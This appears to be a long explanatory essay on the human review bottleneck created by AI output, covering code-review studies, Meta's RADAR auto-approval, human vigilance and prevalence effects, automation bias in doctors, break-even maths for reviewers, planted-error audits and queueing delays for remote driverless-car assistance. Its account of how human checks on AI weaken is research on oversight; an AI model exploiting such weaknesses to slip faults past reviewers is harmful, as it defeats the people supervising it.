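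The paper's November update uses data up to August 2026 from 720,542 engineers at 655 firms. Woodruff (2026) presents the new results in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*.

| After a firm adopts coding agents | Change |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +36% |
| Time from submission to approval | +56% |
| Comments per change | +39% |
| Labour spent on coding | −23% |
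| Labour spent on review | +43% |
| Finished tickets | +14%, borderline significance |
| Bug reports per developer | no significant change |

The estimated increase in finished tickets is now slightly above 12%, which was the largest increase the August version had not ruled out. Better agents or the different sample may explain the change. Either way, companies got more finished work from the tools than the August version suggested, but finished work still grew far less than the amount of code.

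The table also gives a rough idea of how carefully people read. Review labour rose by 43% and pull requests by 36%, so each pull request got about 5% or 6% more labour, and each line of code got about the same as before. Reviewers didn't skimp, but extra reading can't explain most of the 56% increase in approval time. The increase was probably mostly waiting, first for a reviewer and then between rounds of comments and corrections. In the queueing formulas, waits grow as a team's utilisation rises, although the study doesn't report utilisation.

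Companies couldn't shorten these queues by sending each change to whoever was free, because people who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews. At many companies, ten reviewers therefore work more like ten separate queues than one shared queue.

Two days earlier, Woodruff had written that most teams rubber-stamp AI's code and that what they ship breaks more often. After reading the update, he withdrew the first claim and conceded that neither pattern showed up at these firms. He thinks the bottleneck means the checks are working, because more and worse code came in but customers didn't report more bugs. He still cautions that companies that pay for engineering analytics may be more disciplined than most, and that a count of bug reports doesn't measure how serious the failures were. One engineer told Chen and Stratton about outages caused by AI-written code, after which the company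 required senior approval for such code.

Chen and Stratton also used a model to project software output over the next five years. If review continues at its current pace, output rises by 58% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding, output rises by 341%. Neither projection is reliable, since both assume that trends will continue for five years, but the gap between them gives managers a reason to want faster approvals. A company can speed up approvals by making smaller changes and writing better tests, or by approving changes that nobody has read, and approval times alone don't show which it did.

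### Careful reading or quick approval

One company seems to have responded with quicker approval. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a business software firm whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company put no limit on AI spending. The data available for the study covered 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

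By April 2026, output had nearly doubled and about 90% of pull requests were labelled as written by AI. Each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests as before. Within months of the announcement, automated review covered more pull requests than human review, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without commenting.

The share of changes that engineers later reversed stayed flat. That is reassuring about the average change, but there were twice as many changes, so the number of reversals also about doubled. Chen and Stratton's corresponding result is stronger because they found no significant rise in bug reports per developer, even though each developer submitted more changes.

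*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites figures that look worse. They come from a 2025 report on more than 10,000 developers by Faros AI, another company that sells engineering analytics. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, and their average pull request was 154% larger. Review took 91% longer and bugs rose by 9%. These teams may differ from others in ways that also affect bugs, so this is weak evidence that AI caused the increase.

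Faros AI and Jellyfish both profit when managers worry that they can't see where their engineers' time goes. They can also misread their own data. In a post about an early version of the Harvard paper, Jellyfish told customers that pull requests were moving through the pipeline faster, but the later analysis of its data found that approval took much longer. Chen and Stratton had funding from elsewhere, and their agreement allowed Jellyfish to check the manuscript only for confidential information. The study by He and colleagues was similarly independent of the company it examined, which supplied data but took no part in the analysis.

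The Harvard result should therefore carry the most weight for the typical company. He and colleagues describe a single firm with an unusual incentive. Its target counted merged pull requests, so reviewers who delayed a doubtful change made the target harder to meet. The firm is also further along in adopting AI, which writes nearly all its code. If other companies reach that point, their reviewers may start to approve changes without comment too, and an average taken in mid-2026 would not show it.

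### Meta takes people out of the queue

Meta, the owner of Facebook, has moved part of its code review to machines. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026), written entirely by Meta employees, reports that the average change submitted by a person contained 106% more lines than a year earlier. The number of changes per developer per month rose by 51%, and AI agents accounted for more than 80% of that rise. If both figures describe the same changes, each developer produced about three times as much code. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands waiting.

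Meta's response is a system called RADAR, which identifies code changes that can go live without a human reviewer. A statistical model scores the risk of each change, a language model reads the code, and the usual tests run. Approved changes that were written by other software go live after a delay, during which a person can still reject them. Meta has therefore replaced human-in-the-loop validation with human-on-the-loop supervision for part of its code.

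RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and put more than 331,000 of them into use. Engineers reversed these changes a third as often as others, and the changes caused production incidents one fiftieth as often. The comparison overstates RADAR's benefit, because RADAR picks the safest changes, which would have caused less trouble under any reviewer. The effect on speed is also unclear. Adams and colleagues report that the median time spent waiting for and undergoing review was 35% lower, but also that the median time to close a change fell by "over 330%", which is impossible because a time cannot fall by more than 100%.

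RADAR clearly reduces the number of changes that people must review, because it approves some itself. A tool that only advises reviewers does not, since a person must still review every change.

### Why AI assistance didn't make reviewers feel less busy

That difference may explain a puzzling result that Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) report in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. They interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company, most of them among its busiest reviewers. In July and August 2026, they also surveyed a random sample of the company's developers, and 2,590 responded.

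In a survey at one company, 56% of respondents said that keeping up with code reviews had become harder since their colleagues began writing code with AI, while 22% said it had become easier. AI was also widely used for reviewing, with 82% of respondents having tried it. Of those users, 78% said it had made their reviews better and 68% said it had made them faster. Yet people who used AI for review, or used it more, had no less difficulty keeping up than the others. If anything, those who had used it reported slightly more difficulty.

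The survey can't show whether AI review makes the problem worse, because developers with too many reviews also have the most reason to try a tool that might help. One interviewee built a review agent for that reason. The survey is still evidence against the idea that giving reviewers an AI assistant will solve the problem by itself. Even if reviews get faster, the backlog can grow if authors also submit more.

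Authors used to do part of the reviewers' extra work. Interviewees described colleagues who submitted code they hadn't read and left the reviewer to work out what it was for. One said of authors that "they want an approval, they don't want a review." In the survey, 49% said that authors were now more often unable to explain a change, and 26% said less often. Similarly, 60% said that overly large pull requests had become more common, and 13% said less common.

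Thirty-five percent of respondents said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted. More said this had become more frequent (47%) than less frequent (19%). But there was no clear increase in pull requests that went through before a developer who wanted to review them could do so. At this company, at least, the pressure seems to have made reviews less thorough more often than it prevented them.

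These are developers' impressions of their own work. Only 9% of those invited took part, and developers who were frustrated with reviewing may have been more likely to respond. Three of the four authors work at Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools, though the findings are hardly favorable to such tools.

Respondents rated two kinds of remedy most highly. One was for the organisation to treat review as real work and allow time for it. The other was to move work back to the author, for example by requiring authors to address comments from an AI review before asking a colleague. The second eases the review queue because each pull request needs less human attention when it arrives.

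### Confirming a flaw and fixing it

In code review, the time to approval includes both the reviewer's reading and the author's corrections, so a manager can't tell from it which of them is short of capacity. Checking and fixing are easier to separate in security work, where one person confirms that a reported flaw is real and often someone else repairs it.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing uses AI to search important software for security flaws. It produced 23,019 candidate flaws in open-source code, which volunteers often maintain. By May 2026, reviewers had assessed 1,752 of the candidates that the search rated high or critical in severity, and 90.6% of those were valid.

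This leaves the people who confirm flaws with a large backlog of promising candidates. The validity figure applies only to highly rated candidates, and lower-rated ones might be wrong more often. But if nine in ten are valid, checking ten candidates spares a maintainer only about one false alarm. Checking also has other uses, such as showing how to reproduce a flaw or correcting its severity rating.

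For each confirmed flaw, maintainers have to understand the report, write a repair that doesn't break anything else, test it and publish it. Only people who know the project can do most of that work. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to disclose flaws more slowly.

Suppose analysts confirm 40 flaws a week in a group of projects whose maintainers can repair 15. The backlog of confirmed flaws grows by 25 a week. If the company that runs the search doubles its team of analysts, the backlog grows by 65 a week, and users are no safer. They may be less safe, since each report exposes an unrepaired weakness to more people. More validation helps here only if it lets maintainers repair the worst flaws first or if the report comes with a repair they can trust. Someone still has to review any repair written by AI.

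Some open-source projects have begun to limit incoming contributions. *The final bottleneck*, an essay by a programmer, describes Pi, a project that automatically closes pull requests from anyone its maintainers don't already trust and occasionally stops accepting contributions for a while. This keeps the queue short, but it also rejects good work from strangers, the group that future maintainers come from. Maintainers can't treat a real security flaw the same way, because it remains in the software even if they reject the report.

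### Where reviewers come from

If people who know the code do most of the reviewing, a company needs a steady supply of them. Programmers have traditionally got to know code by writing it, and in the firms that Chen and Stratton studied, coding labour fell by 23%. The programmers who moved to reviewing already had years of experience, but someone who starts today in a team where AI writes most of the code will have less experience to draw on.

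Code review has also been a way for senior programmers to teach juniors, by explaining what is wrong with their changes. Newman and colleagues found that 62% of respondents thought their reviews had become less of an opportunity for mentoring, while 19% disagreed. When a junior pastes the comments into an AI agent, the agent corrects the code and the junior may learn nothing. One interviewee described himself as a go-between who passes comments to language models. But opinion was evenly split on whether review had become less useful for understanding the code base, so reading AI's code may replace some of the experience people used to get from writing their own.

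Current reviewers are also getting tired. In the survey, 56% felt more drained by reviewing than they did before AI, and 53% had less patience for it. The typical respondent spent six to ten hours a week on reviews. The survey didn't measure burnout or count how many people left, but a company that loses an exhausted reviewer may need years to replace the lost capacity.

Evidence on hiring is less clear. Some research based on payment and administrative records finds falling demand for novices in jobs where AI assists the work. Chen and Stratton found no significant effect of AI agents on employment, but their August estimate for engineers is too imprecise to rule out a fall of up to 14%. Total employment can also stay level while companies replace juniors with seniors.

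A freeze on hiring juniors takes years to reduce a company's review capacity. Suppose a company has 20 reviewers at 80% utilisation. Each year two leave, and two people hired as juniors five years earlier replace them. If the company hires no juniors for three years, the number of reviewers stays at 20 for about five years, then falls to 18, 16 and 14 in successive years. With the same workload, utilisation reaches 100% in the second of those years and 114% in the third. New juniors would take five years to train, so the company has to recruit experienced people, who won't know its code, or check less.

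### What carries over to other fields

Software can absorb extra review work more easily than many fields because its authors and reviewers are largely the same people. When AI saves programmers time, their employer can put some of that time into review. A patent office can't do this, because if AI helps inventors write applications, the inventors and their lawyers save the time and the examiners only get more to read. The same is true of courts and academic journals. In such places the queue could grow faster than it did in software, even with a smaller increase in output.

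Mistakes also do less harm in most software. Automatic tests catch many faults before a person looks, and a company can often reverse a bad change within minutes. A pull request can usually wait a day for review. A flat rate of bug reports under these conditions is no evidence that reviewers of drug doses or braking decisions would cope with a similar increase. Demirer and colleagues warn that their numbers may not apply elsewhere, because AI is further advanced in software than in any other field.

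The weak link is the finding most likely to apply elsewhere. When a result needs both machine output and a person's judgement, additional machine output adds less and less value unless human judgement increases too. The size of this drop depends on how far the machine can also reduce the work of judging, and σ = 0.25 is an estimate for one industry and one kind of tool.

None of these studies measured the detection rate. Reversals, bug reports and incidents reflect only the faults that somebody noticed after release. Their numbers can stay flat because reviewers caught the extra faults, because the code had few of them, or because nobody has found them yet. Similarly, when He and colleagues observed approvals without comment, the reviewers may have read carefully and found nothing wrong, or they may have barely looked. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to give reviewers work with known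 faults and count how many they find.

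## How reliable is a human check under load?

Psychologists have run tests of this kind since the 1940s, on radar operators, radiologists and airport screeners among others. They have found that people let more faults through as their attention fades over a long watch, miss rare faults more often than common ones, and sometimes give up a correct judgement because a machine suggests something else.

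### Attention fades over a watch

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to study why British airmen watching radar screens missed German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes his laboratory version of the job. For two hours, observers watched a single clock hand move in regular steps around a blank white background. They had to report whenever it jumped two steps instead of one, which happened about 12 times per half-hour, according to Gizmodo. Their detection rate fell steeply in the first 30 minutes and more slowly after that.

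Mackworth also found that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect (Klein and Feltmate, 2025, *The vigilance decrement*). Reminding reviewers to be careful therefore probably doesn't help.

After 75 years, researchers still disagree about the cause. Signal detection theory separates sensitivity (how well a person can tell a fault from a non-fault) from the criterion (how much evidence the person wants before reporting a fault). A tired observer might lose sensitivity, become more reluctant to report doubtful cases, or stop looking. Klein and Feltmate point out that the data can hardly distinguish someone who has stopped looking from someone with a mixture of the other two problems. But the remedies differ. A manager can ask a reluctant reviewer to report more doubtful cases, which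 also increases false rejections, but this doesn't help a reviewer who is daydreaming.

A recent experiment used a task closer to approving a machine's decisions. In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (Ficarella, Maille and colleagues, 2026), 12 volunteers watched a simplified cockpit display for about 90 minutes and accepted or rejected each change the autopilot made. The changes came 8 to 92 seconds apart, and the volunteers reacted more slowly after longer gaps, so having less to do didn't leave them fresher. They were in their twenties and early thirties and applied an artificial rule, so the size of the effect is a poor guide to how much real pilots would slow down.

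Vigilance research applies most directly to human-on-the-loop supervision, where a person must notice a fault among hours of normal operation. It applies less directly to an expert approving a scheduling rule, who already knows there is something to review.

### Rare faults are easier to miss

Reading every item doesn't solve the problem if nearly all of them are fine. Breast cancer screening is a good place to study this because only about 3 in 1,000 women screened have cancer. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, collected 100 mammograms. Fifty showed cancer, and the other 50 came from women who had remained cancer-free for at least two years.

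Over nine months, the researchers slipped these cases, under fictitious names, into the ordinary workload of 14 radiologists at a large urban hospital. They added the cases slowly enough that only about 1% of the mammograms in the workload showed cancer, and no radiologist reported recognising a planted case. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the 14 read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session of about three hours. They knew it was a study, and this time half the cases had cancer.

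The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Between them, the six readers found all 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic, and seven were found by all six, so those images were readable. False alarms rose from 20% of the healthy cases in the clinic to 27% in the laboratory, though that difference could be due to chance.

The two settings differed in more than the number of cancers. A false alarm in the laboratory sent no woman for further tests, so the readers there may have reported doubtful shadows more freely. Evans and colleagues reply that people should, if anything, try harder when the patients appear to be real. Laboratory experiments that vary only the rarity of the target also find that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer. In the first of these experiments, summarised in *Intrinsic motivation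 and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of images with a target from 50% to 1%, and misses rose from 7% to 30%.

Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) attributes it mainly to a shift in the criterion. People can still tell a target from a non-target, but they want more evidence before they report one, and they may also stop searching sooner. Wanting more evidence is sensible in most of life, because a doubtful sign of something very rare usually turns out to be nothing.

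The effect varies a good deal with the task. Some misses are hasty responses that people would correct if they could, as the title of *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) suggests. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) instead attribute misses mainly to wandering attention in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. In some of the experiments that Caruso and colleagues review, the effect appeared only when people learned after each answer whether it was right, which kept reminding them how rare the targets were.

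The prevalence effect implies that a reviewer can become less reliable as the machine improves. If the parcel company's language model goes from one faulty rule in five to one in a hundred, the expert may catch a smaller share of the faults that remain. Any particular kind of fault is rarer still. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a baggage-screening game in which players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

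People also overlook what they aren't looking for. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) describes an experiment in which Wolfe and his colleagues put a picture of a gorilla into a set of chest scans. Of 24 radiologists searching for small white lung nodules, only four reported it. This weakens one of the main reasons for having a human check, which is that an expert will notice violations of requirements that nobody wrote down. An expert who is busy checking a stated requirement, such as mileage, may miss them.

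### Giving up a correct answer

Reviewers of machine output are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. Mackworth's observers didn't have this difficulty, because no machine had already proposed an answer.

Training doesn't seem to remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult advice from ChatGPT. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those with error-free advice.

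However, that gap overstates automation bias. Even a doctor who caught every planted error would have had useful advice on only three cases instead of six, and without a group working without AI, the trial couldn't measure how much of the gap came from having less useful advice.

A later experiment avoids this difficulty by recording each doctor's answer before showing them the AI's. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 doctors working in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. For each question, the doctors answered alone, then saw an AI's answer with the sources it cited. After judging whether each source supported the AI's answer, they could keep or change their own.

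The AI helped overall. Doctors got 70.8% of the questions right alone and 82.6% after seeing its answer. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. But of the 48 cases where the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in only 31.

Whether doctors kept their own right answer depended largely on the AI's citations. They kept it in 23 of 25 cases when they saw no support for the AI's wrong answer in its sources, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought a source supported it. The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign the citations at random, so the wrong answers with plausible sources may also have been more tempting in themselves. Still, the doctors looked at the evidence rather than deferring blindly, and some of it misled them.

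Experience partly protects reviewers against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and then 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

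The effect of time pressure is less clear. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated whether the share of tumour cells in tissue samples was above or below 25%. In 38 of 560 assessments with AI advice (about 7%), they switched from a correct answer to a wrong one. This rate was the same under time pressure, but the wrong estimates were further from the truth.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI and corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra work. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people who oversee AI agents described checking less when they were short of time or when little was at stake. That can be a reasonable choice, like the rational cuts in scrutiny that queueing models predict, but some of them didn't notice at the time that they were checking less.

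### When a check improves the result

A reviewer who misses many faults can still be useful if they don't spoil too many correct outputs. Let p be the machine's error rate, d the reviewer's detection rate and f the false rejection rate, meaning the share of correct outputs that the reviewer rejects or spoils. Suppose the reviewer fixes every fault they catch, and a missed fault and a spoiled output do equal harm.

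Without review, a share 1 − p of the outputs is right. Review adds the faults it catches, p × d, and takes away the right outputs it spoils, (1 − p) × f. It therefore improves accuracy only if

p × d > (1 − p) × f

Solving for p gives the break-even error rate:

p* = f ÷ (d + f)

With a detection rate of 60% and a false rejection rate of 4%, this is 0.04 ÷ 0.64, or 6.25%. The table applies these rates to 1,000 outputs.

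| Machine error rate | Faults caught | Right outputs spoiled | Change in right outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 120 | 32 | +88 |
| 10% | 60 | 36 | +24 |
| 6.25% | 37.5 | 37.5 | 0 |
| 2% | 12 | 39 | −27 |
| 1% | 6 | 40 | −34 |

This reviewer is 15 times as likely to reject a faulty output as a right one, so the review does more good than harm only if there are fewer than 15 right outputs for every faulty one. At an error rate of 1% there are 99, and the reviewer would have to be more than 99 times as likely to reject a faulty output. With the same detection rate, false rejections would have to fall from 4% to about 0.6% of right outputs. As the machine improves, the reviewer has to become more discriminating, so the same reviewer who helped with last year's model can do net harm with this year's.

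The prevalence effect does little to help the reviewer here. As faults become rarer, people reject less of everything, so the share of faulty solutions they reject (d) and the share of correct solutions they reject (f) fall together. The ratio of d to f matters more than either rate alone, and a shift in the criterion may improve it a little or hardly at all.

Chanda and colleagues' counts allow this calculation for real doctors if we treat each doctor as a reviewer of the AI's answer. The AI was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, or 12.5%. The doctors got the right answer in 31 of those, a detection rate of 34%. Of the 644 decisions in which the AI was right, the doctors got the wrong answer in 67, a false rejection rate of about 10%. The break-even error rate for these doctors is about 24%, roughly twice the AI's actual error rate. The AI alone would have been right in 87.5% of decisions,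 five percentage points more than the doctors with its help.

In 44 of the 92 cases, the doctor's first answer was also wrong, and none of those doctors ended with the right answer. A reviewer can correct an output only by using knowledge that the machine lacks. However, nobody had asked these doctors to approve or reject the AI's answers, and a doctor in a clinic can often get that extra knowledge by examining the patient or ordering a test.

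Everything so far assumes that a missed fault and a spoiled output do equal harm, which is wrong in many jobs. The radiologists in Evans and colleagues' study raised false alarms on 20% of the healthy cases. Since 99% of women in that clinic had no cancer, a machine that declared everybody healthy would have made far fewer mistakes. It would also have been useless, because it would have missed every cancer, and a missed cancer can kill, while a false alarm leads to another examination. If a missed fault does ten times as much harm as a spoiled output, the break-even rate in the example falls from 6.25% to about 0.7%.

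A false rejection does less harm if someone can run the machine again and get the same correct output. Reviewers fare worst in the calculation when they replace a correct answer with their own wrong one.

### People and AI together

The break-even calculation predicts that people will often worsen the results of a machine that is better than they are, and experiments mostly support this. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. Adding AI tended to help when people were the better of the two, but adding people tended to hurt when the AI was better.

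Those experiments used older systems, many of them simple classifiers, but later trials with language models have had similar results. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested whether access to a language model improved doctors' diagnoses. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that, among the 50 doctors, those with the AI had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

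*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two trials that followed. In a 2025 trial on managing patients' care, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than doctors without it but took longer. In a 2026 trial, doctors improved whether they saw the AI's opinion before or after forming their own. So doctors have become better at using AI, or the AI has become easier to use. But neither trial found that doctors with AI reliably beat the AI alone.

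Some AI systems now far outperform doctors on written cases. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes a study, published in *Science* that October, in which generalist doctors and an AI system called MAI-DxO separately worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases, the AI was right 83% of the time and doctors with reference materials 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

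The doctors in the study were right 36% of the time and the AI 83%, but no doctor checked the AI's diagnoses, so the study doesn't show whether doctors can usefully do so. Recognising a bad diagnosis can be easier than producing a good one. If overturning a right diagnosis does as much harm as accepting a wrong one, a doctor would have to be about five times as likely to overturn a wrong diagnosis as a right one to improve on the AI in the hard cases. Testing this would require a trial in which doctors review the AI's answers.

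### Reviewers who do catch faults

In most of these studies, people had a few minutes per case, no patient or colleague to ask, and often no way to tell where the machine's answer came from. Reviewers do better when they know the work, have time, can see the evidence and are free to refuse. The doctors who found no support for a wrong answer in its sources rejected it 92% of the time. Very experienced radiologists resisted bad suggestions more than twice as often as novices. In the software firms that Chen and Stratton studied, bug reports showed no significant rise although reviewers had far more code to read. Those reviewers mostly knew the code and could send it back.

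*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* also provides some encouraging evidence from ordinary practice, in a randomised trial with real patients. Researchers who read the doctors' notes could guess only slightly better than chance which doctors had received a chatbot's report on the patient. The doctors apparently weren't just copying the chatbot, though the trial doesn't show how many of its mistakes they would have caught.

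Showing reviewers more evidence can backfire if the evidence only looks convincing. Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians recommendations from a deliberately biased AI and found that adding visual explanations didn't prevent the harm those recommendations caused. The consultancy BCG recommends that a system present arguments both for and against its output. That seems sensible, but BCG offers no measurements to support it.

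### Planting errors on purpose

If people miss faults because they rarely see any, a company can deliberately add some. Airports already do this with software that inserts an image of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray of a real suitcase. A screener who spots it learns at once that it was a test, and screeners whose monthly results are too low have to retrain.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether such planted targets also help people find real ones. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls on 250 screens, only 10% of which had one. In another round, the researchers added 50 extra screens and circled any T on them after the student had answered. For some students, half of the extra screens had a T, and for the others, all of them did. Students then found more of the Ts on the ordinary screens,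 without raising more false alarms.

Planted errors have to resemble the real ones. When students looked for both Ts and Os, they improved most on whichever letter the researchers had planted more often. Eye tracking suggested that they had learned to look towards shapes like the planted ones rather than to search more thoroughly in general. If this carries over to the parcel company, planting rules that overload a van would train the expert to spot overloaded vans but do little to help the expert catch errors involving the insulin.

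Other results are less favourable. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier study that tried seven remedies, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having them search in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also raised false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did no better than having two people read each mammogram. Planted cases might still be preferable when review capacity is short, though, because a second reader roughly doubles the labour.

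Planting faulty rules measures reviewers' performance, even if it doesn't improve it. Suppose the company plants 40 faulty rules over a year and the expert catches 28. The estimated detection rate is 70%, with a plausible range of about 55% to 82%. At 45 minutes each, the planted rules take 30 hours to review, and someone has to keep the 12 missed ones from reaching the vans. Measuring the false rejection rate requires a separate test, with rules the company knows are good.

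An easier but rougher method is to compare how often reviewers reject outputs with how often the machine is wrong in testing. BCG gives the example of a system that is expected to be wrong 20% of the time, while reviewers flag only 5% of its output. Even if every rejection is correct, the reviewers are catching only a quarter of the errors.

### Smaller items and a first opinion

Two other common recommendations have less evidence behind them than planting. One is to give reviewers smaller items. This should reduce the effort of correcting a mistake, which mattered in the labelling experiment, and it allows for breaks. But it doesn't eliminate the prevalence effect. Becker and colleagues cite a study in which people saw half of each display at a time and missed rare targets just as often. Splitting a rule into parts can also hide faults in how the parts interact.

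The other is to have reviewers form their own judgement before they see the machine's. This leaves a record of what they thought, so a company can count how often they drop a right answer, as Chanda and colleagues did. It doesn't prevent the problem, since all of those doctors had committed to an answer first and still dropped it in 17 of the 48 cases where they were right and the AI was wrong. An independent judgement also takes about as long as doing the job without a machine, so a busy team has time for it only on a sample or on the riskiest cases.

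### Losing the skill to check

Reviewers' detection rates can also fall over months or years, because people who stop doing a task get worse at it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced AI to highlight possible growths in the bowel. Experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before the change and 22.4% afterwards.

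The study was observational, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain part of the drop. These doctors also still performed the examinations themselves. Someone who only approves a machine's work gets even less practice, but nobody seems to have measured how several years of this affects a reviewer's detection rate.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests some warning signs that checking is getting worse: reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, reviews take no longer when the work gets more complicated, or reviewers disagree with the machine less and less. None of these proves it, since a better machine would also give reviewers less to object to. A company can tell the two explanations apart by planting errors of the same difficulty every year and tracking how many the reviewers catch.

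Reviewers can try to keep the skill by doing some of the work by hand, but this leaves them fewer hours for checking. If an expert spends 80% of the working week checking route changes and then sets aside a tenth of the week for planning routes without the machine, the same checks take up 89% of the remaining hours. The average wait for approval roughly doubles from 40 minutes.

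## What does waiting for a person cost when answers are needed at once?

A change to a standing route can wait 40 minutes without much harm, but a van that has broken down needs a new plan sooner. The latency budget, the longest acceptable wait for an answer, might be five minutes for the van, half a minute for a driverless car at a junction and a few seconds for two aircraft on a collision course.

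Some answers are useless if they arrive late, such as a delivery plan that is ready only after the delivery windows have closed. Others are still useful when late, but harm builds up during the wait. A car blocking a junction has to move eventually, for example, and every extra minute holds up more traffic.

### Where the time goes

A human answer takes time in five places:

response time = sending the case + waiting in the queue + understanding the situation + deciding + sending the answer back

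Suppose the van's alert reaches the dispatcher in a second and waits 90 seconds while she deals with another driver. She spends 60 seconds finding out where the van is and what it carries, and 30 seconds choosing a plan, which takes another second to reach the drivers. The total is about three minutes, which is within a five-minute limit. With two more drivers ahead in the queue, the total would exceed the limit even though she works just as fast.

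Politicians have paid a lot of attention to the time it takes to send data. In February 2026 US Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven makers of self-driving vehicles about the people who help their vehicles remotely. His office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, gives average one-way network delays ranging from 100 milliseconds to at least 300. It criticises Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, for using staff in the Philippines. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts the median one-way delay at 250 milliseconds for staff abroad and 150 for staff in the United States.

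If a car can wait 30 seconds, a half-second round trip uses less than 2% of that time. The senator's report cites research in which a delay of 300 milliseconds could make remote driving dangerous, but Waymo's agents only answer questions while the car's software stays in control. Their distance from the car therefore matters much less than the time a question spends in the queue, which can grow from nothing to many minutes.

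Understanding the situation is harder to speed up, because a remote agent starts each case with no prior knowledge of it. The same report describes a federal investigation that found a Waymo car had illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. It is unclear whether haste played any part, but a company that presses its agents to answer faster should expect more such mistakes.

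### Why the average wait says little about deadlines

The senator asked for both average and worst-case delays. Some companies gave only the average, which is less useful than the worst case to anyone with a deadline.

Take the ten reviewers who share one queue at 80% utilisation. A proposal waits about 2 minutes on average. The same queueing model also gives the share of proposals that wait longer than a deadline d:

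share late = P × e^(−(capacity − arrivals) × d)

P, the probability of having to wait at all, is 41% here. The team can check 60 proposals an hour and 48 arrive, so with a deadline of 10 minutes (a sixth of an hour) the exponent is −2. This means 5.5% of proposals are late, even though the deadline is five times the average wait. At 95% utilisation, about half are late.

That formula assumes a steady average rate of arrivals. Emergencies break this assumption, because one event makes many machines ask for help together.

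### A surge of twenty minutes

The figures in this example are invented. A team can answer 60 requests a minute and normally receives 30. Demand jumps to 90 a minute for 20 minutes, then returns to 30. The team takes the oldest request first, and each request should wait no more than 30 seconds.

During the surge, the backlog grows by 30 requests a minute. The team clears 60 requests a minute, so a new request's wait in minutes is the backlog divided by 60.

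| Minutes since the surge began | Requests waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 seconds |
| 5 | 150 | 2.5 minutes |
| 10 | 300 | 5 minutes |
| 20 | 600 | 10 minutes |
| 30 | 300 | 5 minutes |
| 39 | 30 | 30 seconds |
| 40 | 0 | none |

The team starts to miss the deadline after one minute. When demand falls back, the team can handle 30 more requests a minute than arrive, so it clears the backlog of 600 in another 20 minutes. Of the 2,400 requests that arrive in those 40 minutes, 2,280 are answered late.

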